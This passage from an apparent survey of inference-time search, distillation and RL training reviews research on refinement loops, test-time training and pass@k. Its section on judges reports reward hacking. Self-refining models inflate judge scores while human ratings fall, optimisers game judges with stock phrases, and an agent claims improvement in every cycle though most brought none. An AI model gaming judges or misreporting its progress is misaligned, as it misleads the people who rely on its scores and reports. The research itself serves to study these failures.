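Higher temperatures strengthened the attraction when Llama-3-8B-Instruct rephrased texts or wrote new ones inspired by them. This can be consistent with the greater variety that Geng and colleagues found, because the two measures are different. Sampling can produce more distinct sentences while also moving the text away from its original tone more quickly, so raising the temperature may reduce repetition but worsen drift.

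Perez and colleagues also compared the pretrained-only and post-trained versions of two models. Post-training strengthened the pull towards low toxicity and made the long-run texts shorter and harder to read. So post-training can change the text a chain ends up with, as well as the model's first attempt.

The straight-line method can oversimplify. With the two Llama models, some chains became cheerful and others gloomy, so the distribution of positivity ended up with two peaks. A single estimated position can fall between the peaks, where few texts end up.

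Specific feedback can guide a series of revisions. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) found that vague requests for improvement often stopped helping or reduced quality after a few turns, while specific requests reliably changed the intended feature without large side effects. With a specific request, such as one for a shorter second paragraph, the person decides what should change instead of leaving that decision to the model.

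### When the judge's score rises but quality does not

Many refinement systems use a second model, or the same one with a different prompt, as a judge that scores each draft and suggests changes. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this setup on 23 college application essays. The same post-trained model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both author and judge for five rounds of revision. Three human annotators also rated each version by the judge's criteria, without seeing the essay's other versions.

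With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Scores and ratings both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. This is reward hacking, but it occurred without the large samples that cause it in best-of-N. The author wrote only one new version per round, and the judge's advice guided it towards text that the judge overrated.

The problem depended on what the judge had seen. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the earlier conversation gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. If so, a simple precaution is to have a fresh copy of the model score the final draft.

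GPT-4 showed less of the problem, and its human ratings were rising again by the end. Both models are now old, but later work has found similar failures. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with stock phrases containing terms the judge scored highly. The score rose, although the phrases added nothing. That judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Training against such a judge can have the same effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), training raised a judge's pass rate from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

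A better judge may not be enough if the evidence of success lies outside the text. In a small pilot reported in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent made repeated changes whose real effect depended on simulated users it couldn't access. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought no improvement or made things worse. A stronger judge read the work and the history of changes, but 44% of the changes it accepted were harmful, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the work contained the evidence of success, the same judge accepted no false improvements.

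Results were better when the simulated users' response decided which changes to keep. The agent did almost as well when it learned only whether each change had passed (an average result of 110) as when it also saw the measurements (113). If this holds in larger tests, most of the benefit came from rejecting bad changes, and the agent needed little more than the pass or fail results to propose better ones.

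## Training on the results of search

When a search ends, the user keeps one response and usually discards the rest, so the next request needs a new search. To avoid this, developers can train the model to directly give the better responses that search finds, then use the trained model as the base model for the next round of search and training. This goes beyond inference-time alignment because each round changes the model's weights.

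### Repeated best-of-N distillation

Distillation means training a model to reproduce the output of another model or of a slower procedure. In best-of-N distillation, developers run best-of-N on each training prompt and train the model to write the chosen response in a single attempt.

If training copied the best-of-N distribution exactly, we could calculate the effect of any number of rounds. We write u for the fraction of the original model's output that scores no higher than a given response.

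1. Best-of-N returns something at or below that level only if all N samples are at or below it, which has probability u^N. After one round of training, this is also the probability for a single response.
2. The second round draws N responses from the trained model, which gives (u^N)^N, or u^(N²).
3. After k rounds, the probability is u^(N^k), exactly as for best-of-N^k from the original model.

For a task with a perfect pass-or-fail check, a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and N = 8, this gives:

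| Rounds of training | Equivalent search with the original model | Success rate of one response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 sample | 0.01% |
| 1 | best-of-8 | 0.08% |
| 2 | best-of-64 | 0.64% |
| 3 | best-of-512 | 5.0% |
| 4 | best-of-4,096 | 34% |
| 5 | best-of-32,768 | 96% |

Five rounds use only 40 samples per training prompt, while the equivalent search needs 32,768 for every request.

Training can fail in the first round, because eight samples per prompt include a success for only about one prompt in 1,250. With 1,000 training prompts, there is a 45% chance that no prompt yields a success, which leaves the developer with no successful samples to train on.

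With 10,000 prompts, about eight yield a success, and further progress depends on whether training on those eight helps with the other problems. If the problems have nothing in common, the model learns eight answers and still solves each of the others once in 10,000 attempts. After five rounds it has solved about 40 of the 10,000 problems, or 0.4%, no better than drawing 40 samples per problem from the original model. But if every problem needs the same unusual first step, training on a few examples might teach the model to take that step often on all of them, and the success rate could rise faster than in the table.

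Training can therefore help in two ways. It removes the need to repeat a search that already works, and what the model learns from solved problems can help it with unsolved ones. The low cost in the table depends on the second effect, because the model has to improve on almost every prompt before it has succeeded on that prompt.

Errors in a reward model compound in the same way. In the court summary example, where 0.1% of summaries contain invented quotations that the reward model scores highly, repeated best-of-8 distillation gives an average true quality of 0.67 after one round, 0.75 after two, 0.48 after three and 0.01 after four. By the fourth round, the loop selects as strongly as best-of-4,096, even though each round chooses among only eight samples.

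### Reaching the same target with a different reward

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists BOND and BonBon among the methods that distil best-of-N into a single model. It also links this target to ordinary reinforcement learning. Best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by N × u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of the model's own responses that score lower. Reinforcement learning with log u as the reward and a KL penalty of weight β multiplies it by u^(1/β), up to a constant. The two match when 1/β = N − 1, so a developer can aim for best-of-8 by using log u as the reward and setting β to 1/7.

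Setting β to 1/32,767 aims for the result of all five rounds at once. Even then, training can't reward a success until the model has produced one.

The value u depends only on how a response ranks among the base model's responses to the same prompt. Balashankar and colleagues call it the calibrated reward and estimate it from 100 samples per prompt. That many samples are enough to separate good responses from average ones, but too few to tell whether a response is in the top 1% or the top 0.01%.

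### Training for a search that comes later

A developer who knows that users will run best-of-4 should train the model differently from one who expects a single response. For example, a policy that always writes responses of quality 0.7 is better for a single response than one that writes a response of quality 1 in 30% of attempts and quality 0.3 otherwise, which averages 0.51. But with best-of-4 and accurate scores, the second policy averages 0.83.

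If quality means safety, the ranking of the two policies reverses for an attacker who samples four responses and keeps the most harmful one. The first policy still gives 0.7, while the second gives about 0.31.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that for any inference-time procedure, some transformed reward makes ordinary KL-penalised training optimal for the win rate after that procedure. Their practical method computes u, transforms it and runs standard reinforcement learning. For best-of-4, they use e^(10u), which weights the difference between a very good response and an excellent one far more than the difference between a bad one and an average one. For an attacker who keeps the worst of four, they use −e^(−10u), which emphasises the worst responses.

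They tested this on PaLM-2 S, which they had post-trained on preferred answers. Compared with the best other training method, theirs raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation, and the worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%. The judge was a larger reward model that matched human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the smaller gains are less certain.

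Their calculations also show that the reward log u, which is nearly optimal for a single response, is not optimal when users later run best-of-4, so distilling one search into the weights is not the best way to prepare a model for another search.

### Distilling the power distribution

Distillation can also use power sampling, which needs no reward model. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that two kinds of training have the same target distribution as power sampling. One is reinforcement learning with the model's own log-probability as the reward, as the formula for the tilted distribution implies. The other is self-distillation, which trains the model on samples from the power distribution, so the best possible student reproduces that distribution exactly.

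The two kinds of training are linked because maximising the log-probability reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising KL(student ‖ power distribution). Training on this second form still requires new samples from the student throughout. Tomihari and Sato instead minimise KL(power distribution ‖ student), which has the same optimum but lets the developer run the slow sampler once, save the responses and train on them in the ordinary way.

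They also prove that the gap between low-temperature sampling and the power distribution depends on how varied each token's continuations are, so a quick change to next-token probabilities can't replace the slow sampler.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had only been pretrained, on power samples drawn with α = 4 for 500 training problems. The table shows the percentage correct on MATH500 for a single response and for the response with the highest average log-probability per token out of four.

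| Model and sampling | Single response | Likeliest of four |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary | 50.8 | 68.0 |
| Base model, low temperature | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Base model, power sampling | 71.4 | 74.2 |
| Distilled model, ordinary | 64.3 | 76.4 |
| Distilled model, low temperature | 72.2 | 76.8 |

At low temperature, the distilled model did about as well as power sampling while using only as much compute as ordinary generation. But the model scored 68.3% at low temperature even before distillation, which is more than the distilled model scored with ordinary sampling. When both models are sampled at low temperature, which is the fair comparison, distillation added about four points.

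The distilled model has the same weakness as its target. Tomihari and Sato extend Xiao and colleagues' condition to any reward, proving that a small increase in α improves average quality only if true reward and log-probability are positively correlated. A version of the model with random weights got nothing right with or without power sampling.

### Why verified data can beat imitation

A model can learn from the rewards given to search results as well as by copying good solutions. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of training with n examples each. One imitates n correct solutions from an expert, and the other uses n of the base model's own attempts, with a reward for each. Fine-tuning on search results counts as imitation here if the developer keeps every correct solution and discards the scores.

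The reward in their theory is zero until the model reaches a correct answer and one for every token of the budget after that, so faster solutions earn more. With a budget of H tokens, and ignoring constants, they show that:

- imitation can fall short by H/√n in the worst case
- a simple method that uses rewards falls short by at most H/n

With 10,000 tokens and 10,000 examples, these come to 100 tokens and 1 token. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap grows as √H.

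The difference arises because correct solutions vary. One may reach the answer directly in 900 tokens, while another goes through three wrong ideas first and takes 9,000. A model trained to imitate these solutions has to learn the whole mixture, which takes more examples when the solutions are more varied. With rewards, a model can instead learn which attempts were better and move towards them.

The result depends on what Setlur and colleagues call anti-concentration, which means the base model has a reasonable chance of beating its own average reward on a problem. This condition fails when success is very rare. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it also beats its average reward only once in 10,000, and almost every label is zero. The theory also covers only experts whose policies are fairly close to the base model, so it doesn't show that verified attempts beat demonstrations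 from a much stronger model, which could supply solutions that the base model hardly ever writes.

In their experiments, best-of-N with a verifier did better than S1, a model trained to imitate long reasoning, at every budget they compared. With Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the advantage of verification grew with the token budget.

### Training on a single problem

In test-time training, the developer updates the weights on the very problem being solved. The model doesn't need to do well on other problems afterwards, or even on average on this one, as long as one attempt is excellent. TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in January 2026, combines this with a store of earlier solutions:

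1. Put one or more starting solutions in the store.
2. Choose eight stored solutions to build on.
3. Have the model write 64 attempts from each, or 512 in total.
4. Run and score every attempt, and add the results to the store.
5. Update the weights to make the best attempts more likely.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 50 steps, then return the best solution found.

In step 2, each stored solution gets a value equal to the best score of any solution built on it, plus a bonus that is larger for solutions that rank highly and for those the search has rarely used. Taking the best score instead of the average keeps a starting point that usually leads to poor solutions but once led to an excellent one.

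Step 5 uses what Yuksekgonul and colleagues call an entropic objective. In the notation used earlier, where a small β puts more weight on the reward R, it is equivalent to maximising

β × log(average of exp(R/β))

When β is very large, this objective is close to the average reward, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the highest reward the model can produce. For example, one policy might always score 0.8, while another scores 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0.5 in the rest. Ordinary training favours the first, because its average is 0.8 and the second's is 0.55. With β = 0.05, the objective is 0.80 for the first and 0.88 for the second, so training favours the second.

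A fixed β that was too small made early training unstable, and one that was too large gave almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. The method therefore adjusts β for each starting solution. It also uses a KL penalty to limit how far the model moves from its original weights.

The model was again gpt-oss-120b, and a run cost about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the result with the two frozen-weight searches described earlier, independent sampling and (on some tasks) OpenEvolve. Each method had the same number of attempts.

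| Task | Best human | Best of 25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First overlap inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second overlap inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | not reported | 1,161 |
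| TriMul on an A100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | 9,220 | not reported | 2,198 |
| Fishing-net programming contest (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | not reported | 567,062 |
| Production-planning contest, millions (higher) | 847.7 | 772.4 | not reported | 848.4 |
| Removing noise from blood-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

TriMul is a competition to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, for one operation used in predicting protein structures.

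TTT-Discover beat both alternatives wherever the paper reports their results, though the comparison with OpenEvolve is weaker than it looks because OpenEvolve's responses were truncated. TTT-Discover did not set a record on every task. A later version of AlphaEvolve had reached 0.9610 on the second overlap inequality, TTT-Discover only matched the best known results for packing circles, and its kernels for another competition were no faster than the best human entry.

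The organisers of the kernel competition wrote that the strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was better executed. A biologist who reviewed the noise-removal program noted that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insight. This matters because some of the program's steps directly optimise the measure the benchmark uses.

### How much of the gain came from the weights

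The comparison with independent samples mixes two changes, since TTT-Discover also builds on earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated them on TriMul. The fastest kernels from each version, all measured on an H100 outside the official competition system, were:

| Training | Builds on earlier solutions | Runtime in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
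| Entropic objective | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Entropic objective, fixed β | Yes | 1,484 |
| Entropic objective, adjusted β | Yes | 1,203 |

Training barely helped without reuse. Reuse alone cut the runtime by 61%, and adding the full training method cut the remaining runtime by 42%, enough to beat the best human result. Search with changing prompts therefore produced most of the improvement, but it stalled well short of the record until the weights could change too. The experiment covers one task, with one run per version, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

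TTT-Discover also needs scores that rise gradually. If all 64 attempts from a starting point get the same score, the reward gives no direction for the update. For the Lean lemma with a success rate of one in a million, a full run of 25,600 attempts at that rate would have a 2.5% chance of containing a valid proof. If the checker returned only pass or fail, training would have no signal until a valid proof appeared. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave such problems to future work.

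### Training a proposer and freezing the executor

TTT-Discover trains a model with 120 billion parameters both to choose an idea and to write its code, so a good idea can get a bad score because of a programming error. Guidance-TTT, the method in *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), splits these tasks between two models. A small model reads a summary of an earlier solution and proposes a change in plain language, and a large frozen model, the executor, writes the program. Only the small model learns from the program's score.

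In the main experiments, the proposer was Qwen3-8B and the executor was GLM-5.2, both post-trained. Each run had 30 updates of 128 attempts. One task, scored from 0 to 100, was to pack irregular pieces tightly.

| Version | Packing score (higher is better) | TriMul, microseconds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained proposer, frozen executor | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Frozen proposer, frozen executor | 84.85 | 1,257 |
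| Qwen3-8B trained to write the whole program | 41.63 | 9,665 |
| Trained proposer that also sees a second earlier solution | 82.12 | 1,167 |

Training the proposer added seven points on packing but only about 2.5% on TriMul. The third row is a poor comparison because a small model writes the code there instead of GLM-5.2. The last row is a reason for caution about the others too, because one extra summary in the prompt lowered the packing score by almost ten points and helped more on TriMul than training the proposer did.

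A fairer test on packing used gpt-oss-120b as the executor. Guidance-TTT kept that model frozen and scored 83.19 at a cost of about $120. TTT-Discover trained it and scored 83.72 for about $283. But TTT-Discover made 25,600 attempts, compared with 3,840 for Guidance-TTT, so freezing the large model explains only part of the saving.

Jiang and colleagues also re-timed TTT-Discover's published TriMul kernel and got 1,262 microseconds instead of 1,161, because their software was different. Many of the competing systems differ by less than that, so beating a record by a few per cent means little unless every entry was timed with the same software.

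*HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a proposer to change an executor's harness, the working environment that includes its instructions, reusable procedures, Python tools and rules about when to restart. The executor makes a series of attempts with the changed harness, and the best valid result determines the proposer's reward.

Ma and colleagues compared three stages on 13 tasks, using post-trained Qwen3.5-9B in both roles. Letting the proposer revise the harness from feedback in its prompt, without changing its weights, improved on the fixed starting harness in 12 tasks. Training the proposer's weights improved the result further in 11. When the task was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest total radius, the total was 1.48 with the starting harness, 2.37 with the proposer before training and 2.64 after training.

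They also compared three places to apply the reward: the proposer's weights, the proposer's prompt and the executor's weights. On both tasks tested, training the proposer gave the best final result for the same number of model runs. The version that trained the executor made only 16 attempts per round, compared with 512 in TTT-Discover, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach works best with many more model runs.

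A harness is readable and works with other models. Ma and colleagues gave the harness learned with the 9-billion-parameter executor to five other models. The average scores of these models over 11 tasks rose by 1.2 to 13.4 points. Their weights did not change, so the models could already carry out the better procedures once they had the new instructions and tools. However, the tools did some of the computation, and these results, like the main results of Ma and colleagues, come from single runs.

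Such a result provides little evidence about latent ability if the harness contains the answer. The system therefore blocks generated tools from reading the evaluator's code or using the network, and tests them before use. Ma and colleagues say that nobody has independently verified these protections.

### What the loop can lose

Repeated selection makes low-scoring responses rarer, even when the difference in score is trivial. Suppose half of a model's poems rhyme, and the reward model scores every rhyming poem slightly above every non-rhyming one. After one round of exact best-of-8 distillation, only 0.4% of the poems don't rhyme. After two rounds, the share is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, and no later search will find a non-rhyming poem.

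A pass-or-fail check avoids this particular loss. If the developer picks at random from the responses that pass, two kinds of correct solution keep their relative shares on average. Developers can also protect variety during the search itself, as TTT-Discover does with a bonus for rarely used solutions. HarnessTTT keeps a second harness alongside the best one, with preference for a harness that adds a new component, as long as it scores within 2% of the best.

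The MATH500 results for the distilled Qwen model may show some loss of variety. Picking the most likely of four responses raised accuracy by 17.2 points for the base model with ordinary sampling, but by 4.6 points for the distilled model at low temperature. The difference is partly because a more accurate model has less room to improve. The drop in pass@k that Talwar and colleagues found after strong sharpening is more direct evidence of lost variety.

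Rare content can disappear even without selection. This is one form of model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own text. If one text in 1,000 uses a certain dialect, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. A model that learns the proportions in that sample exactly will never write the dialect again. If the dialect appears, its share may rise or fall by chance in the next round of sampling and training. The average share over many repeats of this experiment stays at 0.1%, but after enough rounds the dialect vanishes in 99.9% of the repeats and takes over completely in the rest.

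Fresh data keeps the loss from being permanent. If 10% of the training text in each round comes from the original source, a lost dialect returns after ten rounds on average. Larger samples make the dialect less likely to disappear. This model is simpler than real training, in which a language model can generalise from related text or forget things that were in its sample. The numbers therefore illustrate how the loss happens but don't predict how fast it would be in practice.

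Outside verification protects against another kind of decline, in which a model trains on its own errors. In experiments by Mittal and colleagues, accuracy collapsed when models trained on their own log-probability but rose when they trained on correct answers. But a verifier can only check what the model writes, so it can't bring back a correct method that the model no longer produces. A developer who may need that method later should keep the original weights.

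## Whether trained models solve what the base model cannot

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more accurate at maths and programming, but researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or only becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In the second case, a user with a good verifier could get the same solutions by drawing more samples from the base model.

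To test whether training lets a model solve new problems, researchers give the base model and the trained model the same problems, draw k samples per problem from each, and compare their pass@k as k grows. The base model should catch up at large k if training has only made rare successes common, but a gap should remain if the trained model can solve problems that the base model cannot.

The original model can even overtake the trained one. Suppose a benchmark has only two problems:

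| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Training has made the model eight times as accurate with one attempt, but the model has almost lost the second problem.

### Where the base model overtakes

Yue and colleagues ran this test on six maths benchmarks. The base models, which had only been pretrained, were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions came from reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH problems, with a reward for a correct final answer. Both versions got the same prompt, without examples, and up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

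The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. Results were similar for programming and visual maths, though the starting models there were already post-trained.

On AIME 2024, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not, but failed on four that the base model had solved.

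A separate experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B while it trained on 2,000 olympiad-style problems. The table gives results on other problems of that kind and on MATH500, in per cent:

| Training steps | Olympiad, pass@1 | Olympiad, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
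| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the olympiad problems, pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 kept falling. On MATH500, pass@256 first rose by a point, and every trained model in a comparison of six training algorithms scored slightly above the base model. The MATH500 differences are only a few problems, but they make the paper's claim that base models consistently score higher at large k a little too strong.

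The trained model's loss of variety explains only part of the decline. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

They also conclude that all the reasoning of the trained models already exists in the base models, but their evidence for this is weaker. They took two AIME problems, sampled 16 responses to each from a base model and its trained version, and measured the base model's perplexity on the responses, which is low when the model assigns high probability to each token. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the lower-perplexity responses from the base model.

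But perplexity is an average over tokens. In a 500-token response, a single step that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity by only about 3%. A solution could therefore have ordinary perplexity and still depend on a step that the base model almost never takes.

### Longer training

One reply is that the pattern holds only on subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that long enough training on other subjects lets a model solve problems its base model cannot. According to Wu and colleagues, this is the position behind ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which trains a model for much longer than usual and tries to keep it exploring, for example by periodically replacing the reference model in the KL penalty. ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the distilled model that solved all the dice puzzles with 8,192 samples.

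Wu and colleagues compared ProRL and several other trained models with the base models they were trained from. For most comparisons, they drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question. For OLMo-2-1B, they drew 256 samples per question and used only maths questions. The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once.

| Trained model | Both solved | Only the trained model | Only the original model | Neither |
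|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every trained model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance. If a question has a success rate of exactly 1 in 4,096, and two identical models each get 4,096 samples, then nearly half the time only one of them will solve it. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL lost over three times as many questions as it gained.

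On three sets of puzzles, including one on graph colouring, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of the original model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On another set of graph-colouring problems, ProRL solved 96% with one attempt and the original model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the original model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the original model solved 40%.

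The retest shares four authors with ProRL, so it isn't independent, though its results mostly weaken the case for ProRL. The retest gives good evidence that long training can make some problems solvable in practice, but such problems were rare, and the models lost the ability to solve others during training.

The measured gain may also depend on when in training the model is tested. Wu and colleagues followed another training run on the same distilled model. Its pass@256 on the 30 AIME 2025 problems rose from 70% to 73%, a gain of one problem, then ended at 67%, a loss of two. On a larger olympiad set, pass@256 fell from 88% to 80% over 300 steps.

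In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence in a much larger model. They took a trillion-parameter model that had only been pretrained and trained it on problems with checkable answers, without human-written solutions. In their account, an early "discovery" phase widens the range of problems the model can solve, and a long "sharpening" phase then makes it more reliable within that range. In terms of the test, pass@k at large k rises early and levels off, while pass@1 keeps rising.

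Tang and colleagues say the first phase unlocks "dormant pathways", which suggests behaviour that the base model produces very rarely. Their training method fits this reading because it deliberately amplifies reasoning tokens that start with very low probabilities. Behaviour that seems new at k = 1,024 could therefore still appear in the base model at a much larger k.

### What changes inside the model

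Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the effects of training in a model's internal vectors. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They applied the same autoencoder to the original model and all its training checkpoints so that they could compare each feature across them.

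Short training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a post-trained model, mainly strengthened features for layout and notation, such as arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas and the breaks between steps. When Du and colleagues added these features to the original model's internal vectors without training it, the share of answers that were both correct and correctly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so the early gain came largely from presenting answers in a form the scoring program could read.

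Longer training did more than this. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Du and colleagues also ran the sampling test, but on the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They picked 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after training. With 64 samples per problem, the original model solved all 29.

The original model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts on average, and solved 60% of them within four attempts. This is good evidence that training often makes a model reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. But the result comes from a different model, so it doesn't show whether the original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could already solve the problems behind the later ten-point gain.

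### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

Like TTT-Discover, GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. It compares the attempts at one problem with each other and gives each attempt the advantage

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero. For a problem with a success rate of one in 1,000, this happens in 99.2% of groups of eight attempts.

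Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add a small amount of outside help for such problems. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw 256 samples per training problem and record how many it takes to get a correct answer.
2. Pick ten problems that took more than 32 samples and ten that remained unsolved, and fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to them.
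3. Run GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

Three rounds of the curriculum raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 percentage points across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average. The curriculum also raised pass@1 for every model.

Some of what the models gained probably came from the teacher. The 60 worked solutions can't contain the answers to 560 test problems, but Cai and colleagues asked the teacher to reflect on its work, explore several approaches and check for coherence, and a model could apply such habits to almost any problem. The curriculum also changed which problems the models practised on, so the comparison with ordinary training doesn't isolate the effect of the solutions.

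Teacher models can have a larger effect when they supply more text. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a consistently higher pass@k than its base model. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 103,000-problem dataset in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with worked solutions. On the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning gave the higher pass@1, 40.8% against 36.0%. At 256 samples, the model trained on worked solutions scored 66.9%, the original model 63.2%, and the model trained with reinforcement learning 55.2%.

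These results show that training can help a model solve more problems in practice, but training may have added abilities that the base model lacked. The results are therefore poor evidence about what search could have found in the base model.

### Agents that look things up

Zhai and colleagues applied the test to agents, which are models that can use tools over several rounds. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run allows at most T rounds of interaction. They distinguish two effects of training:

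- Capability expansion means that the trained agent can solve some problem that the original agent can't solve in any number of runs.
- Efficiency improvement means that the trained agent succeeds more often in a single run on a problem that both can solve.

The original agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model with one tool that searched ten paragraphs per question. Zhai and colleagues trained one copy with reinforcement learning on 200 questions and another on expert examples for the same questions. They tested the original and both copies on 100 maths problems without the tool and on two kinds of factual question. A comparison question requires facts about two things it names. A bridge question, such as one about the nationality of a film's director, requires the answer from one search to make the next.

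The table shows how many of the 100 problems each agent solved at least once in 64 runs, with up to five searches per run for the factual questions.

| | Original | Expert examples | Reinforcement learning | Gained by reinforcement learning | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

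On the bridge questions, the original agent did slightly better than the reinforcement-learning agent with one run (36.3% against 33.5%), but the reinforcement-learning agent did better with 64 runs. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in maths. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, and that tasks with linked steps made this possible.

The evidence for expansion is thin, though. If training had no effect and each of the six changed bridge questions was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. At a checkpoint 150 steps before the end of training, the agent solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the original. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that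 the agent trained on expert examples missed, while the reverse happened only once. By the same calculation, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, though each kind of training had only one run.

The paper's analysis of the trained agent is also in tension with its definition of expansion. According to that analysis, reinforcement learning shifted probability among strategies that the original agent already had, and most of the change was in how the agent reasoned about what it found. On the five newly solved questions, the original agent would usually find the first fact and then fail to use it properly. Such a shift can make a question solvable within 64 runs even if it was already possible to solve before training.

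The number of searches made a larger difference than training did. These are the percentages of bridge questions solved:

| Searches allowed | Original agent, 16 runs | Original agent, 64 runs | Reinforcement learning, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 61 | 67 | 71 |
| 2 | 65 | 76 | 80 |
| 5 | 68 | 77 | 81 |

With up to five searches per run, the original agent did about as well in 16 runs as it did in 64 runs with one search each. This is again the effect of changing the prompt, since each search adds information to it. Zhai and colleagues argue that a bridge question can't be answered with a single search in any number of runs, but the original agent answered 67 of them that way. Many of these questions evidently didn't need two linked searches.

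### Impossible problems and lucky guesses

No number of failures proves that a problem is impossible for a model. By the 3/n rule, the 64 failures in the agent study are still consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6%. The failures in the ProRL tests, which used at least 1,024 samples per question, are much more informative. In all of these experiments, "expansion" means that training made a problem solvable within a particular number of samples, k.

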